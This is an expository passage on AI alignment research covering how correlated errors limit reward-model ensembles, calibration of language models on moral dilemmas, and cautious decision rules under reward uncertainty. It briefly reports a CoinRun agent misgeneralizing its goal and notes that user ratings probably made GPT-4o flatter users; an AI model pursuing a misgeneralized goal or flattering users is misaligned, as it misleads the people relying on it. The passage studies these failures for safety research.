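The difference between accidental and shared errors can be made exact. Suppose an ensemble has J models, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the error in the average score, and the expected disagreement once the offsets are gone:

error variance of the average = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

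Disagreement here means the average squared distance between each model's score and the ensemble's average. The two quantities always add up to σ². With five models and σ² = 1, they are:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the reward models' errors become more alike, their average score becomes less accurate, but the models disagree less. A system that treated disagreement as its total uncertainty would be most confident in the bottom row, where the average score is least reliable.

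Comparing the models' scores cannot reveal the part of the error that all the models share. Suppose all five models score the bears at 2. They would give the same scores whether the correct score was 2 or −8, if in the second case every model was 10 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that scores cannot distinguish an error common to all the models from a real difference in quality without outside evidence or further assumptions.

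Adding more reward models doesn't remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a system trained on the average of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the system instead approaches the result of optimizing the biased score.

### How much error do models share?

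Recent studies have measured this with language-model judges, which are language models asked directly to assess an answer or text. A common summary is the effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. However many judges there are, this cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive and fixed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested small open-weight models and leading commercial ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The correlations come from RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with reference verdicts, unless marked otherwise in the table.

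| Pair of judges | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| One small model trained with different seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Different small models | 0.24 on average |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 on average |
| The same three, on a safety dataset | 0.60 on average |
| A leading model and a small one | 0.07 on average |

Judges that differed only in their seed shared more errors than different small models did, which fits the earlier findings about pretraining. Adding a second seed to a group of judges raised its effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. Judges from different companies were not independent either. On the safety dataset, the closest of these tests to moral judgment, the three commercial judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote matched the reference verdict 68% of the time, slightly less than the individual judges' average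 of 71%.

Some of the measured correlation may come from mistakes in the reference verdicts. On RewardBench, the three commercial judges matched the reference verdicts about 92% of the time. If 5% of those verdicts were wrong, and each judge also made independent mistakes on about 3% of the pairs, the measured correlation would be 0.56 even though the judges' mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the verdicts at random barely changed the correlation among the small models. But those models make many more mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about the commercial judges.

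Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used more reliable reference answers, each the majority choice of 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% Kohli calculates for nine independent judges of similar accuracy. The items were chosen to include many on which people disagreed, so results might be better on easier questions.

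Given these figures, disagreement among reward models is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If models that fit the same human judgments disagree about a case, at least some of them are wrong, so a system has good reason to be uncertain. Models that agree may all be right or may share an error.

### The coin that moved

Experiments with a video game show that an AI system can miss the one change that should make it uncertain. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character jumps over gaps and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall.

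Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand wall fitted the training levels equally well as goals, so training didn't determine which the agent should pursue when the coin was in the middle of a level. Ideally, the agent would ask for help as soon as the coin appeared in an unusual place. Trinh and colleagues gave it an expert to ask and tried several signals for deciding when to ask. Some used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and others used a detector of unusual images. None clearly did better than asking at random. With the signals based on uncertainty about actions, the agent mostly asked at the wall, after it had passed the coin.

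To find out why, they trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first took the screen as input, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin.

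That study used neither ensemble disagreement nor reward models. Czempin and colleagues (2026) later added an ensemble to the methods for deciding when to ask, and had the expert play the rest of the level after each request. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that asking when the ensemble disagreed did no better than choosing levels at random and asking at their start. The two best methods were asking when the agent's most likely action had a low probability and asking with a fixed chance at every step. Plaut notes that the second works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun.

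Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. Another possible reason is that every member of the ensemble had learned to run to the right. KWIK learning keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, including "get the coin". An ensemble contains only the few solutions that training produced, and these may all be the same.

The same could happen with the two value functions that agree on every executive decision but disagree about the bears. The training process acts like a prior over these functions, though nobody chose it or wrote it down. Suppose training produces the function that counts only human suffering nine times in ten, and the one that counts all suffering otherwise. Five independent training runs would then all produce the same function with a probability of 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 59%. When they did, the ensemble would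 show no disagreement about the bears. If the models shared a pretrained network that made one function much easier to learn, the probability would be close to 100%.

### What moral ensembles would miss

Five models trained on English books printed before 1700, few of which objected to slavery, would probably agree that slavery was acceptable. Using a different random seed for each model would change the order of the books in training but not the opinions in them, so the models' agreement would reflect what people had written at the time. Models trained on today's texts presumably share moral blind spots too. These are by nature hard to list, but likely places to look include harms to beings that cannot write and the views of people who seldom publish.

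Reward models trained on the same annotators' verdicts also share those annotators' errors. If the annotators reward a confident tone or an agreeable answer, every model can learn to do the same. If OpenAI had trained five reward models on the thumbs-up ratings that probably helped make GPT-4o flatter its users, all five might have favoured flattery. Annotators also work from the same instructions and judge the same cases, so if none of those cases involves a product that can suffer, no sample of the verdicts will include one.

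Engineers could vary the annotators, for example by training each model on verdicts from a different country. But the spread would then mix missing evidence with judge disagreement. Suppose two groups of people supply verdicts, and engineers train three models on each group's data. The centred scores might be:

| Case | Models trained on group 1 | Models trained on group 2 | Standard deviation of all six |
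|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney policy | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | −2.1, −2.0, −1.9 | 2.0 |
| Teddy bears | 2.5, −0.5, −2.0 | 2.0, 0.5, −2.5 | 1.9 |

The overall spread is almost the same in both cases, but its sources differ. On the kidney policy, the models agree within each group, so the two groups of people probably hold different views. On the bears, the models disagree within each group and the group averages are equal, so the verdicts probably don't settle the question.

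Mixing very different models is another option. In Hossain and colleagues' safety test, adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from about 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. The small judges may have helped mainly because they made different mistakes, rather than because they had moral insight that the leading models lacked. All the models had probably learned from much of the same internet text.

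Finding errors that all the models share requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can reveal the variance of the ensemble's error if the measures' own errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. In mathematics, a program that checks answers can supply one of these measures. For the bears, they might come from people who have thought carefully about the case and from scientists who can investigate whether the bears suffer. These sources may not be independent of the ensemble, because the models learned partly from texts by people who write about animal minds.

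## Whether models are calibrated on unfamiliar moral dilemmas

A Gaussian process or an ensemble can give a wider range for an unfamiliar case than for a familiar one, and both ranges can still be the wrong width. Researchers check a model's confidence by comparing it with how often its predictions are correct. In most subjects they can look up the right answers, but for moral dilemmas they first have to decide what counts as correct, and studies have used different definitions.

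### Calibration without an answer key

A model's confidence in a verdict can be its estimate of the chance that most people agree, that a randomly chosen person agrees, or that the verdict is actually right. Suppose 70% of people call an action acceptable in each of 100 dilemmas. Two hypothetical models also call it acceptable every time, one with 70% confidence and the other with 99%.

| Confidence | Compared with the majority verdict | Compared with one random person | Compared with the correct verdict |
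|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right 100% of the time, gap 0.30 | Right 70% of the time, gap 0.00 | Unknown |
| 99% | Right 100% of the time, gap 0.01 | Right 70% of the time, gap 0.29 | Unknown |

The same model is well calibrated in one column and badly calibrated in the next, so claiming that a model is overconfident about morality means little without specifying the column.

Predicting how people split on each dilemma is harder than being calibrated about a randomly chosen person's verdict. Suppose everyone approves in half the dilemmas and people divide evenly in the other half. A model that always predicts a 75% chance of approval has zero calibration error, because a random person approves 75% of the time across all the dilemmas. Yet it gives the same prediction for settled and contested cases.

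Nobody has a key for the last column. Some researchers replace it by stipulating whose values count, and others use a text with an accepted moral, such as a fable. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, infer a hidden correct label from people who disagree. They had language models detect which moral concerns, such as care or fairness, appear in more than 100,000 texts, and used some 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability and the correct labels together. The probability that a text belongs to category k is proportional to

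π_k × θ_1k × θ_2k × …

where π_k is how common the category is and θ_jk is the probability that annotator j would give the label they gave if k were correct. By this standard, the models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators.

The method suits a question like whether a post expresses concern about fairness, since a hurried annotator can simply miss it. But it would turn disagreement over a kidney policy into near-certainty. Suppose 60 of 100 judges approve of the policy, and the formula assumes each judge is right 55% of the time. If approval and disapproval started out equally likely to be correct, the odds in favour of approval become (0.55/0.45)^20, or about 55 to 1. The formula would then give approval a 98% probability of being correct, even though 40 of the 100 judges reject the policy.

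### Reward models on unfamiliar text

Reward models are the easiest systems to check for calibration, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of any two responses into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one early model on people's comparisons of two summaries of the same text. They made the material unfamiliar by translating it from English into French, Spanish and German.

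| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompt did little harm, but translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy by almost seven points and hardly changed its confidence. If the model was overconfident at every level, these figures imply that its confidence averaged about 87% on the English summaries and 86% on the translated ones.

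LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the summaries by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random, at gradually increasing rates. Accuracy fell faster than confidence at first, so the model was overconfident about moderately scrambled summaries. With heavy scrambling, confidence dropped too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original summaries.

On heavily scrambled summaries, the reward model seems to become less certain as cases move away from those humans have judged, though nobody built that rule in. But LeVine and colleagues note that people's original preferences may no longer apply to summaries this garbled. If both summaries are nonsense, a model can get a calibration error near zero just by predicting 50%. Strange moral dilemmas are usually fluent and meaningful, so they are probably more like the translated summaries, which gave results similar to scrambling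 about 15% of the words, well within the range where the model was overconfident.

The same study tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, by computing

−log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

for the two responses A and B. Given one familiar and one translated pair of responses, this number ranked them correctly about 73% of the time. It is a little surprising that it worked at all, since the number depends on the level of the scores and comparisons fix only the gap between them.

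*RewardUQ*, a newer and broader study, compares four ways of putting a range around a reward model's scores: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one language model, an ensemble of eight adapters, random masking of the embedding, and the Bayesian linear head. Each method outputs a score plus or minus a margin. If A scores 1.2 ± 0.4 and B scores 0.2 ± 0.4, A's lead is between 0.2 and 1.8, so the probability that people prefer A is between 55% and 86%.

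A range like this counts as miscalibrated only if the observed frequency falls outside it, so a model that answered "between 0% and 100%" to everything would get a perfect calibration score. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. A test of the widening rule would need both measures, because it has to detect ranges that are too narrow on cases far from the judged ones and too wide on cases close to them.

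None of the four methods won consistently, and the choice of starting model mattered a great deal, not only for the Bayesian head. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew. The ETH Zurich team attributes this to overconfidence in larger models, but its other results complicate that explanation. Small models were also slightly overconfident when they were certain. As models grew, confident mistakes became rarer, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common.

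These findings can be consistent with each other. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 comparisons wrong, six of them confidently, and a large model gets 15 wrong, five of them confidently. The large model makes fewer confident mistakes, but a third of its mistakes are confident, compared with a fifth of the small model's. Someone who sees only the mistakes would call the large model more overconfident.

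*RewardUQ* ran its final tests on RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.1, but they weren't measured on moral dilemmas specifically, and RewardBench doesn't sort its comparisons by how unfamiliar they are.

### Ambiguous dilemmas, 2023 to 2026

Most research on how AI models judge moral dilemmas tests chat models, which produce verdicts in words. Researchers usually ask the same question many times and treat the share of answers that favor each option as the model's confidence in that option.

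Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this with 28 models, 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In a clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run the pedestrian over. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. They put each question in six forms, using three wordings and both orders of the two actions, and measured uncertainty by entropy:

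H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers for each action. An even split gives 1, an 80–20 split gives 0.72, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.

Entropy can mislead when answers are pooled across different forms of a question. A model that always picks the action listed first will choose each action half the time once the order varies, so its pooled entropy is 1, the same as for a model whose answers split evenly on every form. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy within each form, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Several of the smallest models that had looked uncertain about clear scenarios were like the first model.

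Most of the 28 models were confident about the clear scenarios and uncertain about the ambiguous ones. But GPT-4, Claude and several other large models leaned clearly one way on most of the ambiguous scenarios, with splits of about 80–20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and a Google model also tended to lean the same way. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models views on clear cases that carried over to ambiguous ones. If so, human judgments made the models more confident where those judgments gave no clear guidance. The study doesn't test this explanation. It also can't show whether an 80–20 split was too confident, because it compares the models' answers with how ambiguous a scenario was meant to be.

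Firm preferences in ambiguous scenarios were the exception among models in 2023 but have since become normal. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models. In each scenario, one action breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". Nineteen of the models usually kept the rule, and in most model families the newer releases did so more firmly than the older ones.

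They then added details that tend to sway people. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that had firmly kept the rule in the original scenario shifted about as much as the others, so a model's apparent confidence in a dilemma was a poor predictor of how far one added detail would shift it.

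In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, the three kinds of detail shifted people's choices by 8, 11 and 12 points, so a shift in a model's choices is not in itself a fault. Most models reacted most strongly to good consequences, while people reacted most strongly to family ties. A model that agreed with people about the original scenarios did not necessarily shift where they did. GPT-4o-mini matched people best on the original scenarios, putting 65% of them in the same category (keep the rule, break it, or too close to call), and its shifts correlated with people's at between 0.28 and 0.50. OpenHermes matched people on only 35%, but its shifts had correlations of 0.52 and 0.61 for two of the three kinds of detail.

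This is the closest any of the chat-model studies comes to testing the effect of distance from judged cases, because each variation is a small step away from a scenario for which the researchers already had a verdict. But the survey collected few human responses per variation. If it divided people evenly among four versions of each scenario, about 33 saw each one, and the measured shift in a single scenario would have a standard error of up to 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model whose judgments shifted exactly as people's do would have shown only a modest correlation with the survey results.

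### One answer where people split

People may agree about an ambiguous scenario, so a better test counts human verdicts case by case. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from earlier experiments in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, 17.3% of people's answers favored the less popular patient. For the models, which answered each question 60 times, the share was between 0.2% and 6.2%.

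On easy choices, where one patient had every advantage, more than 90% of people chose the same patient, and so did the models. The models matched people less well on choices that earlier researchers had designed to be controversial. In several of these, people were split, but most models consistently picked the patient that fewer people chose.

Dickerson and colleagues also let respondents flip a coin. People used this option fairly evenly across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option made little difference, whether it read "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither" does, they are "too similar", or "I need more information".

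Training helped in part. The team fine-tuned four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions, the first 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's last ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% without the option to flip a coin and from 45% to 66% with it. The fine-tuned models also began to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

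Those last two figures are less damning than they look. The training examples described the two patients but not the person deciding. Suppose 30% of people would flip a coin over some pair of patients, 45% would choose the first and 25% the second. A model that estimated these shares exactly and gave the most likely answer would always choose the first patient and miss every coin flip. Comparing answers person by person therefore doesn't measure how well the model estimates the share of people who are undecided. A plain decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 78% of the choices without the coin option, so the remaining errors may mostly reflect differences between people that the data doesn't record.

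Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured the split directly on a wider range of problems. They took posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, had a model rewrite them as neutral dilemmas, and dropped every dilemma that the model could still recognise as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each. They asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones and calculated

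Δ = |share of people who said "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that did|

The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Drawing answers from a panel of different models lowered it to 0.22. Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't help. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and grew to about 0.34 for the GPT models when people were almost evenly divided. In those cases, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

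To see how bad this is, compare two crude strategies.

| Share of people in the majority | Δ if a model always gives the majority verdict | Δ if a model always splits its answers evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Russo and colleagues report roughly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement. A program that always picked the majority's answer would therefore have had an average gap of about 0.25 from human judgments, and so would one that ignored the dilemma and divided its answers evenly. The GPT models did no better on average than the second program, but they behaved more like the first, which requires knowing what most people think. The gap also grows with human disagreement partly because of arithmetic, since any model that sticks to one answer per dilemma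 will show this pattern, even if it always picks the majority's.

Two features of the data make the models look somewhat worse than they are. With 32 judgments on each side, two samples from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average, so part of the 0.34 is noise. Also, the people read the original posts while the models read rewritten versions, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling such posts can change many verdicts.

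A more basic objection to both studies is that someone can think carefully about a dilemma and give the same answer 60 times without denying that others disagree. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users will put similar questions to the same model, so what matters in practice is whether its answers reflect the range of human views. That is a good reason to worry about uniform advice, but a weaker reason to conclude that the models don't know about the disagreement. A model might do much better if asked what share of people would approve.

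Russo and colleagues found a way to bring the model's answers closer to people's. They collected the values that people mention when explaining their verdicts on a given topic, sampled a few for each question, and told the model to reason from those. This improved alignment by 64.3%, but it requires explanations from people who judged other dilemmas on the same topic. There would be none for the teddy bears, and borrowing explanations from dilemmas about pets would assume that the bears are relevantly like pets, which is still in question.

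### Recognising an even balance

Moral dilemmas lack an answer key, so in *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) specify the values of the character facing each dilemma. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas and wrote 11 character descriptions for each. The question is whether the character would find the action acceptable. When the character cares equally about the considerations on both sides, the correct answer is "ambiguous". When the character feels the pull of both sides but gives priority to one, the correct answer is yes or no. People who answered without seeing the key agreed with each other almost perfectly.

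| Model | Correct when the values balance | Correct when one value has priority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 95.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12.5% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-123B | 62.9% | 85.2% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 scored below the one-third expected from random guessing on the balanced cases, because they nearly always gave one value priority. Reasoning models mostly did better than their non-reasoning counterparts when one value had priority and worse when the values balanced, though Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged that the character might accept the action but still answered with an unqualified no.

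When the description said that the character had once favoured one side and now valued both equally, GPT-5 correctly answered "ambiguous" 60% of the time, so the difficulty was not simply that it avoided that answer. It seems to have recognised the balance only when a change of mind drew attention to it.

*CLASH* measures whether a model can work out what follows from someone else's values. It doesn't test whether the model can match the majority verdict or the split in people's judgments, or settle which values are right. The results still bear on confidence, because the uncertainty was written into the questions and the models often gave firm answers anyway. If a model gives a firm answer to three in four stated ties, its firm answer about the bears is poor evidence that the considerations favour one side. All four models tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may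 do better.

### More decisive, no more accurate

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to improve the moral judgment of a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding good moral arguments. They used 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each a conflict between two duties that could not both be fulfilled. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then judged them in pairs, in both orders, and training reinforced the arguments that won. When it judged arguments written by people, the model agreed with human ratings in 78.5% of the pairs on which it reached a stable verdict.

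| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model would look more certain by the measure Scherrer and colleagues used, since its answers depend less on the order of the options. Its accuracy on fables fell by three points, a small drop but larger than chance would easily explain. The fable test, with five possible morals for each fable, was the only one of these tests with a clear answer key. The model also kept siding with whichever party to a conflict was narrating, so its stable verdicts did not come from an independent view of who was at fault.

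Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, improved consistency even more, cutting the share of changed verdicts to 2.1%. With these examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts and called 32 of 587 clear scenarios irresolvable, up from five.

After training, the model described ambiguous scenarios as ambiguous slightly more often (19.1% of the time, up from 16.0%), yet its choices between the actions became more stable. A developer who measured uncertainty by asking the model would therefore conclude that it had become less sure, while one who swapped the options would conclude that it had become surer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, although the pattern recurred in two variants. Their results show that consistency can improve without better judgment, though they don't rule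 out that better arguments can sometimes improve judgment. A system that estimates its own uncertainty from repeated answers may therefore become surer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

### What nobody seems to have measured

No published test appears to sort moral cases by their distance from a reward model's training data and report calibration at each distance. In the closest study, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran 27 models on existing collections of moral cases and studied five in detail. They turned each case into a pair of options and checked whether the model scored the better one higher.

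Each story in Moral Stories, one of the collections, describes a situation and two courses of action, one of which breaks a social norm. Ghazaryan and Dönmez left the norm out of the prompt and tested five models on stories whose norms are relatively unlike the others in the collection. The models preferred the better action in 88% to 95% of pairs. On another collection, ETHICS, they scored between 70% and 75%, and their scores were at most 3.3 percentage points lower on the harder half of the questions.

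These results are encouraging mainly for cases like the settlers, where the setting may be unusual but the verdict is clear. The norms are unusual within Moral Stories, but the models may have learned from many similar cases elsewhere. The study also reports accuracy but not calibration. A model could get 90% of the pairs right whether its stated confidence was 91% or 99.9%.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the format of a question can matter far more than its difficulty. On short everyday cases, one 70-billion-parameter model chose the better action 39% of the time with their standard prompt and 99.6% with a prompt that specified what to look for. If the distant cases in a test also have an unfamiliar format, researchers could easily confuse the effect of format with the effect of distance.

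*MoralReason* (2025) describes training chat models to apply a chosen ethical theory and then testing them on scenarios outside the training set. Scores for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. Training can therefore teach a model to apply an ethical theory to new scenarios, but these scores don't measure whether the model is less sure when it should be.

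The evidence on confidence therefore comes mostly from familiar but contested cases, where many models give firm, uniform answers even though people split. These models fail to represent disagreement among judges, whereas the widening rule concerns missing evidence about distant cases. A model could represent disagreement badly and still become less certain as cases grow more distant, or the reverse. LeVine and colleagues' results give reason to expect reward models to be overconfident about fluent but unfamiliar cases, and the decisiveness of chat models on ambiguous scenarios also suggests overconfidence. But the reward-model results come from one old model and a set of summaries, and neither finding involves a moral case at a known distance from the training data.

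A direct test would not be very expensive. A developer could hold out whole areas of life from training, sort the held-out cases by how similar people rate them to the training cases, and record the reward model's predictions before collecting any verdicts. One verdict per case is enough to check whether the model is calibrated about what a randomly chosen person would say. With 400 cases at each distance and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error would be about two percentage points, small enough to detect a gap like the 20 points LeVine and colleagues found. Checking the model's predictions of how people divide on each case would cost more, because it takes about 100 people to measure the split on a single case to within 10 points, or 40,000 verdicts for each set of 400. The developer is best placed to run the test, since outsiders often can't see which cases a reward model learned from.

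Calibration would still be hard to test on the farthest cases, because people's answers may change. Someone who has just read about the teddy bears may approve because they sound like pets, then change their mind an hour later on remembering the brain tissue. A test could ask the same people again after they had discussed the case. If many of them switched, a model could be perfectly calibrated on their first answers but badly calibrated on their second, and the developer would have to decide which answers the model should predict.

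## What a system should do when it is uncertain

A system that maximises expected reward ignores how uncertain its reward estimates are. It chooses an option with a mean of 2.0 over one with a mean of 0.5, whether the first option's standard deviation is 0.1 or 10. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, averaging over the plausible weights gives E[w]·φ, which doesn't depend on the spread of w.

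This holds for a single choice with no chance to learn more first. Suppose a company's AI can choose a familiar plan worth 0.5 or an unfamiliar one whose value is normally distributed with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Without more information, it takes the unfamiliar plan. If someone could tell it that plan's exact value beforehand, it would switch to the familiar plan whenever the value was below 0.5, and its expected reward would rise from 2.0 to about 2.12. It should therefore ask if asking would reduce its reward by less than 0.12. The answer would add 0.96 if the standard deviation were 4, and almost nothing if it were 0.2. So even a system that only maximizes expected reward can benefit from taking its uncertainty into account, but only when it can ask, test or wait.

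### Three options and a penalty

A designer who wants uncertainty to affect the choice itself can subtract a penalty from each option's mean:

score = mean − β × standard deviation

where β sets how cautious the system is. Let the familiar option have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, keep the unfamiliar one at 2.0 and 1.5, and let doing nothing be worth exactly 0.

| β | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Nothing | Choice |
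|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | Unfamiliar |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Unfamiliar |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0 | Familiar |
| 3 | −0.1 | −2.5 | 0 | Nothing |

The system chooses the unfamiliar option when β is below about 1.15, the familiar one when β is between 1.15 and 2.5, and neither when β is above 2.5. The designer could not work out which β to use from any amount of moral evidence. If the values are normally distributed, a system with β = 1 ranks each option by the value it has an 84% chance of exceeding, and a system with β = 2 ranks it by the value it has a 97.7% chance of exceeding. At β = 2, the system rejects the unfamiliar option even though it has an 84% chance of being better than the familiar one. That caution could be sensible for a plan that might create creatures in pain, but excessive for a new flavour of ice cream.

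Engineers also use a penalty on the variance, or simply take the lowest plausible score. Hahami and colleagues show that these rules, and the plain mean, are all versions of one formula. Imagine an opponent who may replace the system's beliefs p about the reward r with more pessimistic ones, but pays a price for each departure from p, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The system scores each option by the worst the opponent can do:

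score = −c ln E[e^(−r/c)]

Here c sets the penalty on the opponent for making pessimistic changes. They call it β, but in their formula a smaller value means more caution, the reverse of the table above. When c is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing anything, and the score is the mean. When c is close to zero, the score is the lowest value the system considers possible. If r is normally distributed, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2c.

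The variance version can give too low a score with an ensemble. The five reward models that compared the teddy bear plan with the old business gave the plan centred scores of 2.0, −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and −1.0, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.5. With c = 0.5, the full formula gives about −0.86. The variance version gives −2.0, which is below the lowest of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Five are hardly enough to estimate even the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

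The same paper also derives a formula with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty raises an option's score. The formula comes from a standard way of treating choice as inference, where the chance that an option counts as "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward. Averaging over an uncertain reward therefore gives extra weight to the high possibilities. Many learning algorithms favour uncertain options for a more practical reason: trying them provides information. Nothing in probability theory makes a system cautious when it is uncertain, so designers who want caution have to build it in.

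### What counts as zero

Worst-case planning scores each option by the least favourable reward function that the system still considers plausible, then picks the option with the highest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used it to keep their robot out of lava. They explain in an appendix that the choice depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. This problem matters more for moral decisions than for avoiding lava.

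Suppose two reward functions are plausible, and the AI must choose between the old business and a new plan.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old business, raw score | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| New plan, raw score | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Old business, relative to the old business | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New plan, relative to the old business | −4 | 2 | −4 |

The new plan has the better worst case on the raw scores, but the old business does once the AI measures every score relative to the old business. Each function still ranks the options as it did before, and the averages still favour the old business by 1. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so a system that chooses by the worst raw score could be choosing based on where training happened to set that zero.

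The penalty on the standard deviation has the same weakness, because the choice of zero can change which option wins. With doing nothing as the zero and β = 1, the unfamiliar option scored 0.5 and the familiar one 0.3. If the familiar option is the zero instead, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the unfamiliar option's advantage is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.51. It then scores about −0.01 and loses to the familiar option, which scores 0.

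A designer therefore has to pick a reference point, and an unsure system will tend to fall back on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. A robot that uses its starting position as the reference tends to stay put when it knows little. A robot that uses average behaviour from training tries to do what it would have done there. The third option compares each route with all the other routes available. Training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps apart from the lava, and the researchers expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

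They also compared taking the worst case once for a whole route with taking it separately at every step. The second is more pessimistic, since the worst case at each step can come from a different reward function, but it was much more reliable. The robot had only a limited sample of reward functions. Judging a whole route required one function in the sample to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain, whereas judging each step required only some pessimistic function for each kind.

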